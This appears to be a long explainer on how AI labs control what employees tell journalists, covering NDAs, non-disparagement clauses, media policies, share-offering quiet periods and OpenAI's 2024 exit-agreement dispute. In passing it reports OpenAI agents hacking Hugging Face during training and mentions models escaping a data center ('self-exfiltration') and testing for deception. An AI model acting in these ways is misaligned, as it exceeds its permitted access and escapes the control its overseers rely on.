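# How AI labs control what their staff tell the press, and what this does to outside reporting and research

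## What press control is and why AI labs use it

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Like most large companies, they limit what their staff may tell journalists. A reporter who wants to interview an engineer usually has to write to the communications team, which answers reporters, chooses spokespeople and approves public statements. The engineer has usually signed a contract that forbids disclosing company secrets, and works under an internal rule about who may speak to the press.

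Banks and drug makers control what their staff tell the press in much the same way. The practice matters more at AI labs because a few firms hold information that governments, scientists and the public want and often cannot get elsewhere. It affects academics as well as reporters, since researchers who interview a lab's staff need the same people to agree to talk.

### What outsiders cannot find out for themselves

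Anybody with access can test a model once a lab releases it, but until then outsiders depend on what the company announces and what its staff let slip. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not say exactly why. Reuters suggested that the reason might be Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an unreleased system that could do grade-school mathematics, but other reports then contradicted the story, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounted. Outsiders could not examine Q*, so they could not independently settle which account was right.

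Test results raise a similar problem. A lab tests a new model for traits such as hacking skill or a tendency to deceive users, then chooses which results to publish, so readers cannot tell what it left out. They also cannot watch a model during training, when things do go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked the company Hugging Face during training. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) mentions the episode alongside complaints that OpenAI is not open enough about its operations.

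Disagreement among staff may leave no public trace. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told colleagues in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The remark became public when the journalist Karen Hao reported it in *The Atlantic*, and Fortune (2025) quoted it from her article.

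A lab's reasons for releasing a model, delaying it or cutting its testing short can also stay inside the lab for years. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of how OpenAI's safety commitments had eroded. According to Tech Brew, it drew on secret memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, a former head of safety, took while working there. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes were more than five years old when the public saw them. He now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, which is a reason to read them with some care.

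### Four rules that people confuse

Several rules may affect what a lab employee can tell the press. People tend to blame the NDA when an employee will not talk. An NDA, or confidentiality agreement, is a contract that forbids disclosing non-public company information. Separate rules may ban criticism, require approval for press contact, or give employees a right to report danger.

The duty to keep secrets covers any non-public information, whether or not it flatters the company. An employee who tells a reporter "Our next model finished training last week, and it's brilliant at chemistry" has broken the agreement, even though the remark is praise. The duty can also affect much of an employee's everyday work. Citing an account by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's engineers are not allowed to discuss their projects in detail outside the company, and that layered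 permissions on its Slack workspaces limit what information employees can see.

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism reveals no secret. For example, it forbids saying "I think they care more about growth than about safety," which tells competitors nothing they could use. The sentence about the chemistry model would not breach this clause. OpenAI's exit agreement once barred departing staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and treated even admitting that the agreement existed as a violation, according to reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox that Futurism quoted.

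A media policy is a company's internal rule on who may speak to journalists, about what, and with whose permission. An employee who tells a reporter "I work on speech recognition and I like my job" without asking first may have broken the policy, even though the statement is neither secret nor critical. The policy covers current staff, so it normally stops applying when somebody leaves, whereas a contract can bind a former employee for years.

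The right to report danger permits speech that the other rules would forbid. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. For example, an employee might tell a regulator, "My employer certified a safety test that it never ran." The law may protect this statement even though it is secret, damaging and unapproved. Whether the law also protects the same words in a newspaper interview is less clear and depends on the place and the subject.

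A single statement can fall under all of these rules at once, and the employer and employee may then describe it quite differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company told him that a security memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI #8* that this, if true, sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower.

The distinctions also matter when a company changes its rules. If a lab drops its non-disparagement clauses, former staff can criticize its safety work, but their confidentiality agreements may still stop them from giving the evidence. Similarly, an employee who has approval for an interview must still keep the company's secrets. A reporter who gets no reply cannot tell which rule caused the silence, or whether the person did not want to talk.

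Reporters have conventions of their own for what happens when somebody does talk. Attribution terms are the agreement between reporter and source on whether the reporter may use the words, and under what name:

- **On the record:** the reporter may quote the words and name the speaker.
- **On background:** the reporter may use the words but describes the speaker in some agreed way, such as "a person who works on safety at the company".
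- **Off the record:** the reporter may not publish what the source says, though it may help the reporter to know what to ask other people.

Newsrooms define the last two somewhat differently, so a careful source agrees on the terms with the reporter before saying anything. The terms bind the reporter and don't change the source's duties to an employer. An engineer who reveals a secret on background has still revealed it, and the agreement only makes it harder for the company to find out who did.

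### How the practice took shape at OpenAI

OpenAI is a well-documented but slightly odd case, because it started in 2015 as a nonprofit that made openness part of its public identity. Its founders were thinking about their public message before they had settled on a name. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, one of the founders, sent Elon Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that the messaging should above all appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). That was a reasonable priority for a new laboratory that needed recruits.

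In 2019 Karen Hao, then a junior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, spent three days inside OpenAI for the first major profile of the company. She had expected an open welcome, but told The Nerve in 2026 that the staff who received her were "really controlling" about what she could see and whom she could talk to. She added that such control was much more normal for a company, and objected to it because OpenAI called itself a transparent nonprofit.

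*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), a profile of the company, drew on nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation. A lack of authorisation points to a media policy, but employees may fear retaliation whatever the written rule. Hao concluded that OpenAI's conduct behind closed doors did not match its public claims, and that employees' accounts suggested an organisation obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. Because the interview total includes outsiders, it cannot be used to work out how many current employees shared that view.

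Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman* that OpenAI was "deeply unhappy" with the article and refused to talk to her for three years. When she was working on *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about the company, its communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters and then withdrew the invitation, according to a review in The Nation (2025). These are Hao's accounts of her own dealings with OpenAI. By these accounts, the company closed its official channel to her, but she still interviewed many OpenAI workers for the book, and the company lost any say in which ones.

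The communications team was still small when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made the company famous in November 2022. It then grew quickly:

| Date | OpenAI's communications team |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Eight people |
| March 2024 | Twice its size of a year earlier, with new leads for policy, product and partnerships |
| August 2024 | More than 50 people in the US, Europe and Asia, under the first chief communications officer, Hannah Wong |
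| January 2026 | Wong leaves |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announces Jill Hazelbaker, from Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer |

The figures for 2022 and August 2024 come from Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer*, and those for March 2024 come from Axios' *Scoop*. None of these figures measure how tightly OpenAI controls its staff. Wong's department also ran events, brand design, social media and internal communications. A company with more than 100 million weekly users also gets far more questions from reporters than a research laboratory does, and a larger team can answer more of them. OpenAI's head of public relations, Lindsey Held, said in March 2024 that the company aimed to be "really transparent in our communications and forthright about our safety work".

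Wong's departure left the top job empty for ten months. Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* named Lindsey Held Bolton, the vice president of communications, as interim lead, but Forlini says Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, led the team in the interim. Both may have held the role at different times. Hazelbaker had turned the job down in the spring, but OpenAI later said she would start in early December and report to Brockman, now its president.

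### The case for control

Executives have stated some of the reasons for these rules, and others are inferences from the nature of a lab's business. The reasons do not all support the same rule. For example, a good argument for keeping secrets may do little to justify banning criticism.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason. Part of a lab's advantage is knowledge that a researcher can give away in a sentence, such as which kind of data helped or which promising method failed after six months of work. A competitor who reads that in an interview gets the benefit of the research without funding it. The researcher may not notice the disclosure, because knowing what failed does not feel like a secret. US law also protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a lab that let its staff talk freely could weaken its legal claim against someone who stole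 one.

Security requires broader caution about what staff say. A lab has to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker would want to know who has access to the weights, which tools those people use and what worries them, and a staff member can reveal all of this in a casual interview. Someone who requests an interview may not be a reporter, and sending every request through a communications team lets somebody check who is asking.

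Some technical details are dangerous to publish, no matter who owns them. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent. A newspaper that quoted the prompt accurately would give the method to every reader, and a later correction could not undo that. This is probably the strongest argument for secrecy, because the harm falls on the public and so matters even to people who don't care about the company's profits. But it only justifies withholding the method, not the fact that the model failed the test.

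Labs have reason to require approval for what staff tell the press even when no secret is at stake, because staff can be misquoted. Researchers talk in hypotheticals and probabilities, and a remark about what a model did in one contrived test can become a headline about what it normally does. A trained spokesperson makes fewer slips and can ask for a correction. A lab may also doubt that its side will get an equal hearing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes its writer as "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that have not happened yet. The Q* episode both supports and weakens the case for press control, since fragments from inside OpenAI caused confusion but also filled a gap that the company had left by explaining so little.

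Staff safety became a more pressing concern in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI and included a threat of murder. Fortune (2026) quotes Lehane as saying that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". An attack like this on its chief executive gives a company good reason to keep the names of junior staff out of the press. But interviews on background would often do that too, while still letting staff speak.

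Finally, a lab needs some of its statements to be consistent because it answers to regulators, courts and investors. If two employees describe the same safety test differently, one of them may seem to have misled somebody. A share offering increases the risk, because US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares beforehand, and a casual remark about next year's revenue could cause serious trouble. Umoh, in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*, quotes Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years, describing the head of communications as an "early warning system for the enterprise" who assesses risk alongside the other managers.

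Labs that want a consistent message have at least as much reason to control executives as engineers, and executives are harder to control. In *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, Palazzolo describes a series of awkward or embarrassing public moments for OpenAI's leaders as the company and Anthropic head towards public offerings. Palazzolo suggests that the communications job may have stayed empty partly because such people are hard to manage.

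## How communications teams handle interview requests and approve statements

The communications team can affect an interview at several points between a reporter's first email and the printed quotation. The table lists the usual steps, some illustrated by incidents at particular labs and the rest based only on what large companies generally do.

| Step | What the communications team does | Documented at |
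|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides whether to answer, and how fully | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Choice of spokesperson | Decides who will talk | OpenAI |
| Preparation | Briefs and rehearses the spokesperson | General corporate practice |
| Ground rules | Agrees on attribution terms, subject and length | Google DeepMind |
| Press officer in the room | Listens, and sometimes interrupts | OpenAI |
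| Checking of quotations | Asks to see or change them before publication | General corporate practice |
| Follow-up | Asks for corrections or adds a statement | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |

An incident at a lab proves that its press officers took the step at least once. It doesn't prove that they always do.

### Deciding whether to answer and who will speak

A press officer sorts requests by who is asking, when the article will appear and what it will probably argue. The response ranges from a full interview to silence. In early 2026 TIME published interviews with Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind who now criticizes the industry. He had also written speeches for Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook and managed crises for Elon Musk at SpaceX. TIME asked his former employers for comment. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, declined, and Musk's companies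 did not reply. A DeepMind spokesperson disputed his main argument but would not give a quote on the record.

A company can also refer reporters to something it has already published. In June 2026 Anthropic took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public and announced this in an unsigned two-paragraph post. It declined to comment further, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, so reporters could quote the post but not question anyone about it.

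If the team agrees to an interview, it normally chooses the spokesperson. A reporter investigating a failed safety test might ask for the engineer who ran it and get a vice president instead. The vice president can explain the company's plans and is less likely to give away a secret, but may not know how often the model failed or who wanted to delay the release. According to Karen Hao, OpenAI's staff chose whom she could talk to when she visited in 2019.

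A communications team's goals probably affect which interview requests it welcomes. Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) profiled Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees corporate and strategic communications at Google DeepMind, where the external communications team had 15 people. Her priorities included maintaining the lab's lead in science and helping people understand AGI. The lab is known for AlphaFold, the protein-structure program behind chief executive Demis Hassabis's Nobel prize. A request about protein research would fit these priorities better than one about a dispute over safety testing.

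### Preparing the spokesperson and agreeing on terms

Most large companies prepare spokespeople for interviews by giving them a written briefing and a practice interview. The briefing covers the reporter's earlier articles, the likely questions, the points the company wants to make and the subjects it would rather avoid. Spokespeople also practise moving from an awkward question to an easier, related one.

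AI researchers may need a press officer's help more than most people do. Many of them talk about "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug. A press officer could make an interview more accurate by helping the researcher explain the figure, but could also advise leaving it out, which would keep readers from learning how likely the researcher thinks a catastrophe is.

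The press officer and the reporter also agree on attribution terms, and often on the length and subject of the interview. Under the terms of DeepMind's reply to TIME, the magazine could report a spokesperson's position that the lab had always told a balanced story about AI's risks and benefits. But readers got a paraphrase from an unnamed person, so they cannot hold anybody to the exact words. A company may reasonably want this arrangement because it can correct what it sees as an error without starting a public quarrel with a former colleague.

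### When a press officer sits in

Press officers often attend interviews or listen in by phone. They can note what the employee promised to send, supply missing facts and step in if the employee is about to reveal a secret. Their presence also reminds the employee that the employer is listening, which probably makes frank answers less likely.

In October 2026 Vanity Fair published a video interview with Sam Altman in which an OpenAI publicist intervened. Everything-PR's *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Altman* (2026), a trade-press account that draws on several news reports, describes the exchange. The interviewer, Vanity Fair's editorial director Mark Guiducci, brought up Laura Reiley, a journalist whose 29-year-old daughter had died after confiding in a chatbot based on ChatGPT. He asked whether chat logs could help researchers understand how people in crisis reach decisions. The publicist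 then said that two minutes remained and asked to move on to what was next for the company.

Altman said he could stay a few more minutes and answered the question. He called it one of the hardest facing anyone who builds this technology, and doubted that OpenAI should give researchers private conversations without the users' consent. OpenAI later said that the interview was running over time and that its staff asked to schedule another time to talk after Altman had answered.

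A shortage of time doesn't explain why the publicist asked for a different subject, although the interview may well have been running late. As Everything-PR pointed out, Reiley had written about her daughter's death in *The New York Times* in August 2025, so OpenAI could have expected the question. The attempt to change the subject also backfired, because several news outlets mentioned the publicist in their headlines. Most employees would find it much harder than Altman did to overrule a press officer, and the public might never have heard of the exchange if it hadn't been filmed.

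### Checking quotations and asking for changes

Some companies ask to see quotations before publication. A reporter may welcome an engineer's check of a technical sentence, but letting a press office approve quotations lets the company withdraw remarks that were accurate but embarrassing. In 2012 *The New York Times* told its reporters to refuse if a source demanded such approval as a condition of an interview.

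Podcasts may give companies more control. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote in an online forum that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. The researcher added that hosts have a reason to cooperate, since they usually want to interview other people from the same lab. This is one insider's impression and may not describe every lab.

After publication, the team may ask for a correction, send a statement or complain. In 2022 Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, and researchers at Oxford co-wrote a paper claiming that AI could feasibly wipe out humanity. DeepMind asked Motherboard, Vice's technology site, to remove the company's name from a story about the paper, and the site reported the dispute in *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. DeepMind had a reasonable point if Hutter had done the work in his university post, but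 readers also had reason to care that one of the company's senior researchers held this view.

A team can also respond to an article by refusing the reporter's next request. Hao, for example, says OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years, though reporters can rarely prove why a company stopped replying.

### Embargoes, invitations and company-owned media

Communications teams don't only respond to requests. They also decide which reporters get information early, in person or at all.

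In an embargoed briefing, a company shows reporters a product or paper before its release, and the reporters promise not to publish until an agreed time. Technology companies and scientific journals commonly use embargoes. Reporters get time to read a long technical document and ask questions, so the first articles may be more accurate. But some embargoes also forbid showing the material to outsiders, so a reporter cannot ask an independent scientist whether the results are convincing. The company also chooses which reporters to invite, which gives those who want to be invited again some reason to avoid annoying it.

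An invited profile involves the same exchange on a larger scale. The reporter gets hours with executives and a look around the office, while the company chooses which rooms the reporter sees and most of the people they meet. The article may still be critical, as Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI was. A company can reduce that risk by inviting reporters whose earlier work it liked, or by withdrawing an invitation, as OpenAI did when Hao was writing her book.

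A company can avoid outside reporters by publishing its own material, such as blog posts. OpenAI has reportedly also bought TBPN, a technology talk show. A host who works for a lab may still ask its executives good questions, but the lab pays the host and can end the show, so viewers have less reason to expect uncomfortable questions there than on an independent programme.

### What DeepMind's staff could say about extinction

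Approval rules usually concern who may speak, but a company can also ban discussion of a subject. Vishal Maini, who used to work on communications at DeepMind, said in September 2026 that the lab had once barred public discussion of extinction risk. Maini co-wrote a DeepMind post about AI safety in 2018, so the ban probably applied around that time. This is one former employee's allegation, but such a rule would have been hard to miss in a communications job.

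The dispute over Hutter's paper fits Maini's account but doesn't confirm it. DeepMind was avoiding association with a claim about extinction, which a company might do without forbidding anyone to make the claim. If there was a ban, it had ended for the leadership by May 2023, when Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind executive, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

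The rule Maini described doesn't match DeepMind's current practice. Fortune (2025) reported on a 145-page safety paper in which the lab discussed existential risks that could "permanently destroy humanity" and considered human-level AI plausible by 2030. In August 2026 Ibrahim, by then DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk.

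Maini says DeepMind once kept extinction out of public discussion. Hunter-Torricke joined in 2023, when the lab's leaders were already discussing it publicly, and his complaint is different. He told TIME that he had "only told half the story" in his years as a communications executive. In his view, AI leaders talked about nuclear fusion, new materials and curing all diseases while playing down the danger of lost jobs, inequality and damage to democracy. He was also disappointed by the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, because he thought technology companies had pushed it towards speculative and technical risks. He thinks speculative dangers got too much attention compared with ordinary ones.

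DeepMind denied that its story had been one-sided. A Google spokesperson also said it was false that raising concerns internally about the company's business with Israel's government was "essentially off the table", and said employees were welcome to express their views. Google said the summit had led to important conversations about safety and to frameworks the company still uses.

Hunter-Torricke helped write DeepMind's public messages, so he knows what they emphasized. But TIME noted that he went public just as he was launching a nonprofit, the Center for Tomorrow, and considering a run for the UK parliament. He did praise Hassabis as personally "very responsible", which makes it less likely that he simply holds a grudge. He has also signed a confidentiality agreement, which he intends to keep, and he declined to discuss specifics. Outsiders can check whether DeepMind's published statements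 are balanced, but they cannot see which drafts or subjects its communications team rejected.

### Media policies and personal accounts

Outsiders mostly have to infer a lab's media policy from who talks to reporters, who posts online and what happens to them afterwards. The evidence is better for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind than for Meta and xAI.

Employees who told Hao in 2020 that they were not authorised to speak implied that OpenAI required permission. OpenAI later wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that employees may donate to and advise political candidates in their personal capacities, and that they then speak for themselves. It was answering questions about Leading the Future, a political group that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife support. An engineer could not safely treat this statement as permission to give a reporter an interview.

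Executives at OpenAI appear to have much more freedom. People who spoke to The Information said some candidates for its top communications job told company representatives that the work was hard because Altman and others have a "long leash" in public. The same people said Altman appears to set his own agenda.

Google staff have criticized company decisions under their own names. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X about Google's deal with the Pentagon: "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." Fortune (2026) quoted the post in May and reported that several employees had criticized the deal publicly. Firstpost reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had written in February that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches. Turner's post is better evidence that Google tolerates public criticism, because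 he was attacking something his employer had done, while Dean was stating a general principle.

An interview tests a media policy more than a post does. Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at DeepMind in the UK, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said, in remarks that IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* repeated. It is unclear whether Google approved the interview. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that DeepMind's contracts contained a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, though Google says it does not plan to enforce the ban after staff leave.

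Anthropic's staff went further in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a post quoted by the writer Cal Newport. Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make far more capable systems reliably do what people intend. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). On PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said one could have imagined the staff distancing themselves from Coxon instead.

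These posts are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming opinions from senior safety staff. They are weaker evidence about what a junior engineer may say, or whether Hubinger could describe a particular failed test. Opinions about extinction also agree with what Anthropic's leaders have long said about AI, so tolerating them shows less than tolerating an attack on its business would.

Employees' personal posts can confuse the public about a company's position. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote about a hypothetical way to coordinate a global slowdown in AI capabilities, saying "I would likely press that magic button." Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, replied with a joke image that appeared to mock campaigners for a pause. Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every company and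 country joined. The podcaster Liron Shapira thought Krier's reply contradicted Hassabis. He complained that nobody could tell where DeepMind stood and wanted Google to clarify. Krier made his account private but did not delete the post.

Much less is known about Meta and xAI. Meta refused to comment on Hunter-Torricke and Musk's companies said nothing, but how they treated one article doesn't show what their engineers are allowed to say. Musk often posts about his companies' business, but that is weak evidence of the rules for his staff.

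The DeepMind researcher who described podcast editing also tried to explain why posts are often franker than interviews. The researcher guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists on the record if they trust them to be careful, and withdraw permission from those who cause trouble. By this account, speaking to the media without permission is much more serious than publishing a provocative post, and employees may believe alarming things as long as they don't give reporters an alarming headline. They can avoid doing so by, for example, saying "self-exfiltration" when they mean that a model escapes from the data center. The researcher advised audiences to assume that anyone speaking publicly for a large company is holding something back.

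Another participant objected that this arrangement could mislead the public. If safety researchers may appear on podcasts only when they don't call the race to build superintelligence reckless, listeners will hear optimism and assume the experts are calm. The critic thought researchers in this position should consider resigning and saying why. The DeepMind researcher replied that press officers are there to protect the company's image, and that a cautious media policy is weak evidence of whether other parts of the company can be persuaded to work more safely. They disagreed mainly about whether a normal corporate rule is acceptable when the company's product may endanger everyone.

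### Share offerings and quiet periods

A company preparing to sell shares to the public enters what is commonly called the quiet period, when the law limits its publicity. US law forbids it to offer shares before it files a registration statement, which describes its business and finances. Regulators may treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an illegal offer. After filing, the company can talk to investors, but most written offers must be made in a prospectus, the official document for buyers. Companies usually remain cautious about publicity for about 25 days after trading begins, because dealers still have to supply the prospectus until then.

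The law lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice with few details, and Anthropic's two-paragraph post in June 2026 looks like one. Companies may also keep releasing the kind of factual information they normally give customers. So Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* exaggerates when it describes Anthropic as "legally prevented from telling you anything".

An interview can still cause trouble for a company that is about to go public. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. Regulators can also make a company delay its offering. Some executives seem less worried about this. Campbell's *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* describes Musk posting details of an agreement with Anthropic while SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was preparing to list.

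These rules give lawyers a strong reason to stop an employee from predicting next year's revenue to a reporter, and a weaker one to stop the same employee from discussing extinction, since such a warning is unlikely to encourage anyone to buy shares. But safety can matter to investors too. Anthropic warned in its filing that its position on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A lawyer might therefore want to check that staff do not contradict what the company has told investors about safety.

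Hubinger, Marks and Benton posted about extinction under their own names in September, between Anthropic's confidential filing in June and its first day of trading on 19 November, so the quiet period evidently did not stop senior safety staff from discussing the subject. It may have affected less visible conversations, such as interviews that Anthropic declined. The staff restriction that reporters have linked to the listing concerned share sales. Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reported that the company was considering whether to make employees sell their shares on preset schedules.

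The listing also brought rules that will still apply after the quiet period ends. Regulation FD, a US rule on fair disclosure, bars a listed company's senior officials from giving important information to selected investors before the public gets it. The rule doesn't cover ordinary conversations with journalists, but a careful legal department may still want to approve more of what staff say. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect public ownership to test the company's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success.

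## Confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses

Former employees are valuable to reporters because they know the company and no longer need its permission to give an interview. But the contracts they signed may still limit what they can say. A single document often contains both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause.

### How the clauses work

Employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, as a condition of the job. It covers non-public information such as code, training methods and test results. The duty to protect trade secrets usually lasts as long as the information stays secret, though some contracts set a limit of a few years for less important material. If an employee breaks the agreement, the company can fire them, ask a court to forbid further disclosure and sue for its losses.

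A non-disparagement clause is valuable to an employer mainly because it covers true criticism. Defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging statements that are false. OpenAI's old exit agreement went further and covered "derogatory statements" made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to the text quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post. An accurate account of a skipped safety test could fit that description.

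Employers often put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. The departing employee accepts a payment, gives up the right to sue and promises not to criticize the company. Someone who wants to stay free to talk can turn down the payment. Some clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticize the employee. A company usually enforces the clause by suing for damages, but the financial harm from a critical blog post is hard to estimate, so the employee cannot know beforehand how much a breach might cost.

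A non-disparagement clause can also forbid the people who sign it to mention that it exists. If a reporter then asks ten former employees about a lab's safety work and hears no complaints, the reporter cannot tell whether they are satisfied or have promised not to criticize the lab.

Three AI labs are known to have used non-disparagement clauses, on quite different terms:

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, some UK staff |
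|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance; outside the US, sometimes on joining | On joining |
| What they got for signing | They kept equity they had already earned | Severance pay, or the job | The job |
| How long it lasted | For life | Not public | No end date |
| What they risked | Their equity and a claim for damages | A lawsuit | A lawsuit |
| Whether the clause was secret | Yes | Yes, according to one former employee | Not reported |

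### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. A person who worked there that year replied to the post that the early version did not threaten equity, because OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and staff had none. In 2019 the company set up a for-profit arm and began paying employees partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. After a set period of work the units vest, meaning that the employee has earned them. Employees at most startups can reasonably treat vested equity as theirs.

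OpenAI required departing staff to sign a release of claims to keep their vested units, which were pay they had already earned. A letter told them to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to a passage from Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox that the blogger Hasnain reproduced. The release contained a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, so OpenAI was offering them nothing new for their silence. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand a long document.

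People who signed the agreement could still lose their vested equity if they later broke it, according to a passage by Piper that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. They had also accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, after several important employees had resigned and people were guessing at their reasons. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". Sam Altman replied on X the next day that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity. He apologized for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have".

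Piper's second article, on 22 May, made that harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. According to Business Insider, Altman signed incorporation documents for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023. The documents gave that company very wide power over former employees' holdings. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

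Altman's signature doesn't prove he had read the relevant passages, since executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare for them. Kwon's signature is harder to explain that way, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language. The documents don't establish what either man understood at the time, but they show that the threat came from the company's standard papers, not from an overzealous manager. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". She was referring to the equity, not to non-disparagement clauses in general, which are common.

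### What the releases did

Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units and releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations unless those obligations were mutual. The emails varied in effect. In one, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another released its recipient only from the bans on criticizing the company and recruiting its staff.

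The recipient of the second version wanted to announce the release from the non-disparagement agreement, but the duty to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply, so even saying "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement" might have been a breach. The person wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason.

Beth Barnes, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a different doubt. She had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and later got an email saying she was released from it. But the agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, so she was unsure whether the email was legally binding. OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing someone after telling them in writing that they were free to speak, though a cautious person might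 still have wanted a signed document.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and that only five had publicly reported being released from them by about the start of June. The 500 figure is a rough upper estimate because it comes from a list of former staff, not signed agreements. Several people on the original list replied that they had never signed, including Geoffrey Irving, then research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

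The post also proposed a way around the secrecy. Some internet companies used to publish a "warrant canary", a statement that no government had secretly demanded their users' data. If one did, the company could delete the statement, and readers would notice that it had gone. Similarly, the post invited former OpenAI staff to say so if they were free to criticize the company, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The method doesn't prove that any particular silent person has signed an agreement, because people also stay silent when they are busy or dislike publicity.

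In August 2024 Altman wrote that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees and its right to cancel vested equity. Former employees have since criticized the company under their own names, though the change left their confidentiality agreements in place.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

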